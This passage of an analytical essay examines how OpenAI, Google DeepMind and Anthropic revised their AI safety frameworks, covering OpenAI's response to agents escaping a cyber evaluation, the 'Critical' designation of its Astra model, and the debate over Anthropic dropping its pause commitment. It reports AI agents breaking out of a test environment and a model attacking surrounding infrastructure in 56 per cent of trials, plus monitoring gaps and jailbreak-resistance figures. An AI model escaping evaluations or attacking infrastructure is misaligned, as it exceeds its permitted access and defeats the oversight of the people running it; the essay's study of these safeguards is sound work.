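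OpenAI's monitoring had the same gap. The company mainly monitored the internal use of its frontier models and its main runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model could use tools, and the agents that escaped were in the part it did not cover. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed the gap to the company having underestimated what the model could do. A framework built on thresholds depends on the company knowing roughly how capable its models are before it decides how to handle them.

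### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It had reached that conclusion the night before. By 1 September it was sure enough to designate Astra as its first Critical model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened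 browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that took control of the host computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is stronger evidence than Anthropic had for its biological threshold in 2025, because a working attack on real software is conclusive, unlike a written biology exam.

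### What the framework required and what OpenAI did

For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not defined that standard. It had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not do so in time.

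In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The framework did require the extra safeguards during development, but a strict reader could still object that the instruction was to halt, with no exception for work under better controls.

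OpenAI has two possible answers. The halt applied to models that had reached the Critical level, and until 1 September OpenAI had only failed to rule that level out. By then it had also said that the safeguards must stop malicious users from getting such attacks out of Astra, and quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by Astra itself. It is arguable whether this amounts to a Critical standard, because OpenAI gave aims and methods but did not say what level of performance would be enough. For instance, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its own tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections back up the refusals, but a reader cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85 per cent would have been too low.

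The timing also meant that the halt never took effect. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release in the same post. Four days earlier, it had restarted the large training run it had been holding back. OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were good enough, whereas in the hypothetical 2023 case outside auditors had confirmed this first.

Still, the substance of the requirement was that a Critical model should not go ahead on High-level protection, and OpenAI seems to have met that at real expense:

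- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The break-in prompted this pause, before the finding about Astra.
- It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still waiting in September.
- It required automated monitoring of every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and from 7 August of all use of Astra with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

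In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said this monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Constantin called that "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because the figure leaves out computing power used for other work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security, and that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first.

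OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what the agents had done in July. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. The result is encouraging about this one failure, but it is weaker evidence about failures that OpenAI has not yet seen, as the July break-in was before it happened.

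OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals in any of these posts. It slowed down alone in a close race, even though its framework gave it a way to argue for doing less.

### The rewrite that has not appeared

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would change the framework to cover training as well as release. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

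The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November included no new version of the Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, after releasing Astra, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview arranged by the stages of a model's life (research, internal use and release). The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 had not replaced the Preparedness Framework either. OpenAI (2026) wrote it to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

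The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the break-in, and divided responsibility for biological and cyber risks among senior staff in existing teams. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before going public. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree about whether what remains is a team, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, noted that they agree on how the work was divided and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

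The 2023 framework would have made this easier to judge. It gave the Preparedness team specific jobs, including bringing all the risks together in a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. The 2025 version gives no duties to a team of that name, so OpenAI could reorganise the team without breaking the framework.

### Google DeepMind's three versions

Google DeepMind presented its first framework, in May 2024, as exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. It defined Critical Capability Levels, its name for capability thresholds, in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It also described increasing levels of security measures and of safeguards for release, but did not settle which levels applied at which threshold, so readers could not tell what the company would do about a particular model.

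Google DeepMind's second version, in February 2025, filled much of that gap. It recommended a security level for each threshold, with the strictest for models that could automate AI research. It required a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a misuse threshold. It also added an approach to deceptive alignment, the danger that a model might deliberately undermine human control while appearing to cooperate.

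In the same version, Google DeepMind described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It reasoned that one company's security does little for the public if thieves can steal a similar model from another. Anthropic took much the same position a year later. Google DeepMind's condition is looser than OpenAI's, which applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model and requires OpenAI to announce what it is changing. The February version was therefore more specific about what good protection would be, but less definite about whether Google DeepMind would provide it.

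In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its plan five months earlier. Both developers were well informed and had seen much the same evidence, so their opposite decisions suggest that the evidence was inconclusive. Google DeepMind also began to require safety cases for large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities, and not only for their release. The following summer, after the break-in, OpenAI also came to see the period before release as important.

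### What prompted the revisions

Google DeepMind attributed its revisions to research and talks with outside experts, and the new thresholds fit that account. The release dates suggest that international summits were also an influence. The first version came out four days before the Seoul summit, and the second came out six days before the Paris summit, which was the agreed deadline for companies to publish their frameworks. Such a deadline can make a company finish a document, but it has no bearing on whether the contents are right.

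OpenAI's reasons for its 2025 rewrite included more frequent releases, a growing number of competitors and its experience with the first version. That experience explains why it stopped regrading models with their safeguards on. The growing competition explains the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without protection. OpenAI named no company that had done so yet and, like Anthropic in 2026, loosened a rule to deal with a conflict it expected. The release of a new model, o3, the day after the rewrite did not depend on the looser terms, because OpenAI did not rate o3 as High in any category.

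The 2026 changes had the strongest evidence behind them, because a break-in had exposed the gap in monitoring and working attacks had shown what Astra could do. They were also the only changes OpenAI put into practice before writing them into its framework. That order makes sense in an emergency, but until there is a new framework, an employee who thinks OpenAI has skipped the new monitoring can cite only a blog post, not a clause in the company's rules.

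## The view that a published plan is a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon its pause commitment but broke a promise by doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz holds much the same view. They argue that Anthropic's staff told people the policy bound the company, and that people relied on this, for instance by taking a job there or criticizing the company less, which benefited Anthropic. They conclude that when Anthropic later loosened the policy, it owed something to those people, even if the 2023 policy was unwise and the new one is better.

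### What Anthropic's staff told people

The best-documented evidence is a public exchange on LessWrong in October 2023. A critic had complained that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would actually pause, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were "very clear", that the critic had evidently not read the policy, and that such complaints were "exceedingly lazy takes". Mowshowitz records that Hubinger quoted the policy's pause commitment as proof. Hubinger had helped draft the policy, as he disclosed in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), whose title presented such policies as a better version of the pause that campaigners were demanding.

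Habryka says that exchange was typical. In the discussion under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he reports that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka had been asking them about Anthropic's earlier assurance that it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, which he thought it had broken. Many of them disputed that, but told him that the scaling policy, unlike any vaguer assurance, was an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. Some added that the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Outsiders have only Habryka's word for these conversations. Karnofsky couldn't recall hearing such claims, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

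After Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, Habryka cited the 2023 exchange as evidence of a broken promise. Hubinger replied that he had only been answering a critic's claim that the policy did not state its conditions for pausing. He said that it did state them, and that whether Anthropic might later change them was a separate matter.

Habryka answered with a hypothetical comparison. A LessWrong user worries that the site might share his private messages with outsiders, and Habryka scolds him for not having read the privacy policy, which plainly forbids it. A week later, Habryka uses a clause that lets him change the policy and shares the messages. Habryka could truthfully say that he had only described the policy as it stood at the time, but the user wanted to know what would happen to his messages.

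Habryka's argument is stronger. The critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and a right to rewrite the conditions bears directly on that. But Hubinger was more careful in 2023 than the much-quoted lines suggest. Further down the same thread, he agreed with Habryka that the commitment was relatively weak on pausing, because Anthropic could always become free to continue by finishing the security work on its list. He put more weight on the conditions Anthropic would set when it defined ASL-4. In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to write that definition, so the part of the policy that Hubinger thought most likely to bind the company in the end was among the first to be dropped.

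### Who relied on it

The commenter aysja told Karnofsky that many people had relied on the pause commitment and made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans as a result.

That was a reasonable request, and critics have only partly met it. Ruben Bloom, who has also worked on LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that he should worry less because the company would not push the frontier. When that assurance lapsed, he says, the scaling policy took its place. By his account, the employees were justifying their own part in the AI race, so they wanted less criticism from him.

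Habryka thinks the policy helped spread the belief that China couldn't steal Anthropic's models. When people told him that the United States had to build powerful AI before China did, he would answer that China could simply steal the models, and they would reply that Anthropic had committed to preventing it. Habryka had thought from the start that no company moving at Anthropic's speed could keep out state hackers. He believes that some of these people would have chosen a different strategy if they had known this too.

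He also makes the much larger claim that the AI safety community moved, by his estimate, about 60 per cent of its talent and funding into if-then commitments and the tests meant to trigger them, when it could have campaigned for direct limits on AI development. Karnofsky objected that interest in testing predated the commitments, that tests have other uses, and that most people in the field worked on neither. METR replied that only two or three of its current employees had left full-time technical safety jobs to join it, though another commenter named more than a dozen who had been active in AI safety beforehand. The true share is hard to establish, and it matters less than it may seem, because people who backed the whole approach were relying on a theory about how companies and governments would behave. Anthropic's word was only one part of that theory, so the company can hardly owe them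 for everything they put in.

The best-known advocates of this view relied on the policy least. In 2023 Habryka could see no realistic way its security conditions would force Anthropic to pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote after the rewrite that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. Both describe trust they saw other people place in it. Their reports may well be accurate, and an engineer who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment and still works there has good reasons not to complain in public. But few such cases are on the public record, so the claim that people relied on the policy is the weakest step in the argument.

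### What Anthropic gained

Habryka thinks the policy made it socially acceptable for Anthropic's employees to work there and reduced the criticism they faced, while many of them became very rich. He doesn't accept that senior staff were misled, because some had drafted the policy and were almost certainly involved in changing it. Mowshowitz adds that even if some employees were sincerely mistaken, Anthropic benefited enormously from the mistake, and outsiders shouldn't treat that as an accident. The philosopher Robert Long makes a milder charge, comparing the pause commitment to the supposed promise not to push the frontier. He describes both as strong impressions that went beyond Anthropic's official position and benefited the company.

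Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had recruited thousands of people, and that many had joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies almost always become more interested in adopting it. He offers this as proof that good behaviour spreads. It is also some evidence that a reputation for good behaviour helps Anthropic hire people its rivals wanted.

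Amodei doesn't say which practices the recruits named, so it is unknown how much of that gain came from the pause commitment. Mowshowitz also doubts the testimony a little in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), because applicants to Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture and may therefore name a practice the company is proud of.

### The bet on a pause

The 2023 argument also led to a bet. Hubinger had said there was a substantial chance that the policy's commitments would force Anthropic to pause. To test this, Habryka opened a play-money market on Manifold, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments … cause them to pause scaling* (2023). Only a pause of a month or more would count. Habryka and Hubinger would decide the outcome together, and if they disagreed, Habryka would ask five other people in turn, with Karnofsky third on the list. In early 2025, the market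 price implied a 21 per cent chance of a pause, and that autumn it implied 11 per cent. By April 2026, Mowshowitz put the chance at about zero.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though Mowshowitz counts it in the sceptics' favour. The market was small and covered only the security commitments of October 2023. One would expect a price near zero if the commitments had no force, but also if they worked perfectly, because a company that finished its security work on time would never have to pause. Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 security was in place when it first released a model under that standard, although it had narrowed the standard eight days earlier.

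The market's rules are more revealing than its price. When a trader asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments, Habryka answered that the market would resolve to "no" unless the replacements were more or less strictly stronger. Otherwise, he reasoned, the old commitments would not have mattered. He was treating revision as one way a promise to pause could fail. Hubinger's later defence depends on distinguishing revision from failure.

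### Why a promise has to be costly to break

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people sometimes gain by giving up their freedom to choose. In one of his examples, a man wants to persuade a seller that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe him, because he would clearly rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. He can change this by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to believe him. Schelling made a similar point about a company's "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because its promises would be worth so little.

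A company will likewise keep a pledge to delay a model only if breaking it costs more than the delay. Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model whose safeguards aren't ready, and a delay is equally likely to cost $20 million, $80 million, $140 million or $200 million. Breaking a firm promise would cost the company $150 million in lost staff, customers and reputation. If the company has kept the right to revise the promise whenever it likes, getting out of it would cost $40 million, from bad press and internal argument.

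| Cost of the delay | Firm promise | Promise the company may revise |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Company delays | Company delays |
| $80 million | Company delays | Company revises |
| $140 million | Company delays | Company revises |
| $200 million | Company breaks the promise | Company revises |

The company would keep the firm promise in three cases out of four and the revisable one in only one. Suppose an engineer would give up $100,000 a year to work for a company that would really delay, and a rival offers her $50,000 more than this company does. If she thinks the promise is firm, it is worth three-quarters of $100,000 to her, or $75,000, and she takes the job. If she knows the company can revise it, it is worth $25,000 and she goes to the rival. The company therefore does best if it keeps the right to revise the promise but she believes the promise is firm. Anthropic's critics say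 roughly this happened, though they differ on how far anyone intended it.

The revisable promise also holds only when delay does the developer little harm. Delay is likely to hurt the developer most when its model is very capable and rivals are close behind, which is also when outsiders most want a promise to hold.

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company was using the 2026 rewrite to find out which firm commitments would achieve the most, now that politics had turned out less favourable than it had expected. Habryka replied that a company can't find this out by trying out firm commitments, because a commitment it is only trying out isn't firm. Mowshowitz allows for something between a firm commitment and a trial. He thinks Anthropic's policy did a good deal for safety while it was "softly binding" and the company had a record of treating a breach as serious. On this view,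 Anthropic's own behaviour had made the policy hard to revise, and the rewrite made it easier.

### Judging each change on its merits

Karnofsky wishes people would ask whether a change to the policy is a good one, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic reason to doubt this approach in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on economic policy that helped win them a Nobel prize. They showed that the best plan when a government announces it may no longer be the best once people have acted on it, even if nobody has learned anything new in the meantime. Economists call this time inconsistency.

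Patents are one of their examples. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so cancelling the patent looks right on the merits. The same reasoning applies to every patent, but if the government followed it each time, inventors would expect their patents to be cancelled and would soon stop inventing.

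A pause commitment has a similar weakness. The company benefits early, when engineers accept jobs and critics hold back, but has to pause only later, when a model is ready, its safeguards aren't, and the engineers have already joined. Dropping the commitment may look right on the merits every time, and may even be right, but nobody will give up anything for the next commitment from a company known to reason this way. Mowshowitz thinks this has already begun, and he now reads Anthropic's commitments as "only statements of intent", which count for something but are not true commitments.

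The comparison with patents isn't exact. Kydland and Prescott described a temptation to break promises even when nothing unexpected happens, whereas Anthropic did learn things between 2023 and 2026, such as how ambiguous its biology tests would be. A rule that ignores real discoveries can be worse than no rule. Their argument therefore doesn't show that Anthropic should have kept the old policy, only that "the new version is better" can't be a complete defence, since a company could truthfully say the same every time it escaped a promise that others had already relied on.

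A statement of intent can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models what economists now call cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and bind nobody. One person knows something and sends a message to another, who then acts. The message can carry a lot of information if the two want nearly the same outcome. If their interests are far enough apart, the listener learns nothing, because the sender would say whatever produced the response they wanted.

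This helps explain why thoughtful people read the same policy so differently. Someone who thinks Anthropic's leaders want what the public wants can learn a lot from their plans, binding or not. Yudkowsky expects competition to override whatever the leaders say they want, and advises people to count only outcomes and ignore promises not yet kept. On his view, the policy was always empty talk. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic has an obligation, because people who treat a promise as empty don't rely on it. Habryka would have to answer that Anthropic's staff discouraged them from treating it as empty. He recalls that employees often dismissed or insulted people who said Anthropic would revise the policy to get out of its commitments.

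### "The policy always said it could change"

Anthropic was always open about its right to revise the policy, and from 2024 its escape clause also covered the possibility that rivals would be careless. Critics accept this but think these terms justify less than Anthropic needs them to. According to aysja, people expected Anthropic to adjust particular safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure that was the policy's main attraction. Mowshowitz thinks the passage about rivals read like a provision for emergencies, and says that if Anthropic meant it would hold back only when everyone relevant did the same, it should have said so.

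Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes, because other projects he had worked on ended up looking almost nothing like the original pitch. He said nobody should expect a completely new way of managing risk to be right the first time. Another commenter objected that those projects hadn't made safety commitments to the public. When an ordinary venture changes direction, it mostly disappoints backers who knew they were taking a chance, but many of the people who relied on Anthropic's policy thought the company was telling them what it would do.

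Karnofsky also denied that Anthropic could, in practice, revise its policy at any time. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to get it. This is a good point, since it means revising was difficult. But outsiders largely couldn't see or measure that difficulty, so they had little basis for deciding how far to rely on it. Habryka has drafted the notice he thinks Anthropic should have given people in 2023. According to his draft, the policy committed the company only to announcing changes and passing them through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and changes might take effect at once. The engineer in the example could have made an informed choice after reading that, and she might have gone elsewhere.

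### When keeping the promise would be worse

Karnofsky's other main reply is that a company can do harm by keeping a bad promise. A binding commitment helps keep a company from doing the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future correctly. Otherwise, it makes the right decision harder. He came to think that people who write such commitments misjudge the future more often than he had supposed.

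Habryka mostly agrees. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic is trying to do, and says the company should never have published it and was right to abandon it. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks pausing because of the policy would have been a mistake, since it would have looked as though Anthropic had accidentally made a foolish promise, forced itself out of the race, and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Mowshowitz writes that practically nobody wants Anthropic to keep its old commitments merely because it made them.

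One commenter came close to that position, comparing the pause commitment to a threat of nuclear retaliation, which deters an attack only if the enemy believes the country will retaliate even when it gains nothing by doing so. By this reasoning, Anthropic needed a reputation for keeping its word even when that was a bad idea, so that the race might never reach the point where its commitment was tested. The commenter wasn't sure that a credible commitment would have prevented the race.

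Habryka holds that the people who broke the promise are still accountable for having made it. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing but still owes the friend an apology. Anthropic's case is worse because, on Habryka's account, the trouble was foreseeable. He had told employees for years that the company could not meet its later security standards and would end up changing them, and he says almost all of them dismissed the warning. If he is right, Anthropic was mainly at fault for making the promise in 2023, and only partly for giving it up in 2026.

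Long suggests that an employee who called the policy a commitment should have fought the change or should now say plainly, "we decided to break our commitment". Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, took a step towards this kind of accountability when he held Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly, well before it had to choose between the old policy and a new model, but thinks it should still lose trust. If a company loses no trust for breaking a promise whenever the change is an improvement, it has little reason to be careful about what it promises.

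In April 2026 Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was importantly costly. Seven months later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei explains that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, which is close to what the 2023 policy would have required. The delay is longer than the month specified in Habryka's market, but Anthropic chose it freely, nine months after dropping its pause commitment. It is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back, but not much evidence about whether its promises can make it do so. Whether the delay was costly is also debatable. Amodei called it very substantial, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's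 shares jumped on the news. Mowshowitz never defined "extended" or "importantly costly", so he will have to decide whether the delay meets his conditions.

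## The view that a published plan is a draft to learn from

Holden Karnofsky wants companies to treat their safety plans as works in progress, and to admit mistakes without fear. When he defended Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, he complained that people had come to treat the old version as a "sacred cow". If he had foreseen this, he would have argued for a far less ambitious policy at the start.

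### What the policies were for

When Karnofsky and METR began promoting such policies in 2023, he wanted the policies to act as forcing functions inside companies. He also wanted companies to try out safeguards that governments could later require, and he hoped developers and governments would come to agree on which abilities were dangerous and how to respond.

None of these goals depends on an unbreakable promise. The first requires only that companies would be embarrassed to fall short in public. Legislators find it easier to require a safeguard that several companies already use, whatever those companies have promised about the future. Test results can change minds even if the company that ran the tests hasn't committed to act on them. Karnofsky says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal, though he thought a few companies with a big lead might conceivably slow down somewhat.

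He considers the results mixed. He says many of the most promising AI laws mainly require companies to have such a policy, but he sees no law close to demanding specific, ambitious safeguards. He gives the policies some credit for companies acknowledging greater risk and spending more on safeguards as their models improved on tests of dangerous abilities.

### How a strict pledge can distort a risk assessment

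Karnofsky's most distinctive argument is that a strict pledge can make a company worse at judging its own models. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the policy's higher thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached those thresholds. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

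Finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic and, Karnofsky thought, of little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. The tests were ambiguous, so the people interpreting them could easily have yielded to that pressure. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, so his account is evidence of the pressure but not of a false finding.

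Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once a finding no longer carried such heavy consequences. Its record since then supports him only in part. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold, which could have obliged it to stop under the old policy as he read it. But in August, after it had dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic had stated more confidently in its public Risk Report than in the private version that the threshold was still some way off. It still had commercial reasons to play down the finding. It also made the November declaration in a filing to investors, whom it could not lawfully mislead, so securities law may explain the admission as much as the new policy does.

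A company could instead keep the heavy consequence and have an outside reviewer make the finding. Karnofsky favours outside review but calls it high-stakes and experimental. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing. He thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices. He prefers to run pilots first and commit to regular review later.

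His other complaint is wasted effort. The work towards ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but the goals for ASL-4 were so daunting and abstract that staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope the requirement never took effect. He also suspects that the ASL-3 rules drew some security staff away from more useful routine work.

### When a public goal works

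Karnofsky concluded from this experience that a public goal works as a forcing function when it is ambitious, achievable and useful under a wide range of circumstances. He compares this to a five-kilometre run, where a runner who tries to beat her own best time will go faster than one who tries to beat the world record.

Karnofsky's example of success is resistance to jailbreaks in chemistry and biology. This required good classifiers, which engineers had to build into Anthropic's products and keep fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and someone had to decide which customers could have exemptions. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections. The people doing these jobs worked in different departments and had other priorities. The policy made the goal official, which allowed the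 Responsible Scaling Officer to bring them together. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without the policy or something very like it.

The ASL-3 security standard did less well, partly because staff disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that version even without its most demanding new controls. Neither reading was a useful target, and the standards for the higher levels were out of reach.

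The rule is sensible, but Karnofsky's best example doesn't clearly satisfy all of it. He is "pretty uncertain" whether resistance to jailbreaks on these few topics was worth the effort, since moderate resistance on many topics might have done more good. The jailbreak work shows that a policy can make a company do something difficult, but it doesn't show that the company chose the right thing to do.

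Choosing goals by what a company can achieve also has a drawback. The original policy based its requirements on what would make the risk low. A company that meets an achievable goal may still be running a large risk, and readers could wrongly assume the risk is low. Karnofsky's answer was to separate what safety would take (now in the recommendations for the industry) from how dangerous the models are (the Risk Reports) and what staff should aim for (the Roadmap). This works only if people read all three documents, because a company could meet every goal on its Roadmap while falling further behind its own recommendations.

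### Methods for finding a plan's assumptions

Planners in other fields have developed procedures for learning from a plan. Researchers at RAND devised one for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners could no longer extrapolate from existing trends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

1. List the plan's important assumptions. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly should it prove false.
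2. Work out which of these could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose a signpost for each vulnerable assumption, meaning an event or measurement that clearly shows it becoming more or less secure.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true or, if its failure would be welcome, to bring that about.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

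In a later book of the same name, Dewar applies this to a dinner that depends on warm, dry weather. If the morning forecast is for rain that evening, that is a signpost, and the host can postpone the meal or move it indoors.

Identifying a plan's assumptions, the first step, is harder than it sounds. When the RAND team studied a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they and its writers agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit in the documents and eight unstated. One unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would work well in battle. Looking back at a sample from the list, Dewar and colleagues judged that only the unstated assumptions were arguably important. If that is typical, a safety plan's own list of assumptions is a good start, but someone should also search the rest of the document for unstated ones.

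Rita McGrath of Columbia Business School and Ian MacMillan of the Wharton School introduced discovery-driven planning in 1995 for companies entering unfamiliar markets. MacMillan told Knowledge at Wharton that in such conditions a planner should "know from the start that the plan is wrong". The planner begins with the result that would make the project worthwhile and works backwards to what would have to be true to achieve it.

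McGrath gives the example of a writer who wants to earn $100,000 a year from a newsletter at $10 a month. Fees take about 16 per cent, so she needs roughly $119,000 in subscriptions, or 992 paying readers. If one visitor in five subscribes, about 5,000 people have to visit. She tests this assumed rate at checkpoints before spending much. She might first offer the newsletter free to see if anyone wants it, then ask those readers to pay. If only 2 per cent agree instead of 20, she needs to reach ten times as many people and may decide to stop.

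*Putting Discovery-Driven Planning to Work* (Cooper, McGrath and MacMillan, 2008) defines success as the most useful learning for the least money. This is close to what Karnofsky wants from a safety policy, but the method is stricter than revising a plan when it seems wrong. Planners decide in advance what they will test and when, and they add money only as their assumptions survive the tests. MacMillan would redirect a project that fails its test or, if that doesn't work, shut it down. A company that applied this to a dangerous model would need something very like a pause commitment.

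The comparison with business is limited by how much harm a failure can do. MacMillan advises companies to fail cheaply and to avoid any project they could not abandon without great harm to their customers, suppliers or staff. AI developers can't count on a first failure doing little harm. For this reason, Shah and colleagues reject waiting to observe severe harm before acting, so developers have to learn from tests that would do little damage if they went wrong. OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation of cyberattacks should have been such a test, but the agents broke out of it.

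### Google DeepMind's assumptions, 20 months later

Shah and colleagues did much of RAND's first step in April 2025. They named five core assumptions, explained how the plan depended on each and gave the evidence for it. They stated explicitly what would falsify the first assumption. The other falsifying conditions in the table follow from how they defined the assumptions.

| Assumption | What would count against it | Position in late 2026 |
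|---|---|---|
| Developers keep using the current approach, which combines more computing power and data with learning, search and better algorithms | Progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, or a new approach replaces this one | Holds so far: leading companies still pretrain large models and refine them with reinforcement learning, and progress has sped up |
| AI does not stop improving when it matches the best people | Systems level off near the best human performance on one task after another | Holds so far: Anthropic's automated attacks on its own filters matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons |
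| The arrival date of very capable AI is uncertain, and 2030 or earlier is plausible | Strong evidence that such systems are much further away | Early dates look more plausible, judging by what Anthropic's leaders expected in February |
| Automated research could set off runaway acceleration | Returns to research fall too quickly for the process to sustain itself | AI has sped up research, but nobody has shown a runaway |
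| General abilities do not leap unless computing power or research effort does | A large, sudden and broad improvement from a modest increase in those inputs | Unclear |

The assumption about the current approach could fail in two ways. If progress stalled, much of the research in the plan would become irrelevant, but the danger would also be less pressing. If a new approach replaced the current one, Shah and colleagues say many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink them fundamentally. They thought a stall was unlikely before 2030, because the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year and a detailed study found no technical barrier to that continuing.

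The assumption about timing, "uncertain, and possibly soon", is compatible with almost any news, so nobody will learn much by tracking whether it holds.

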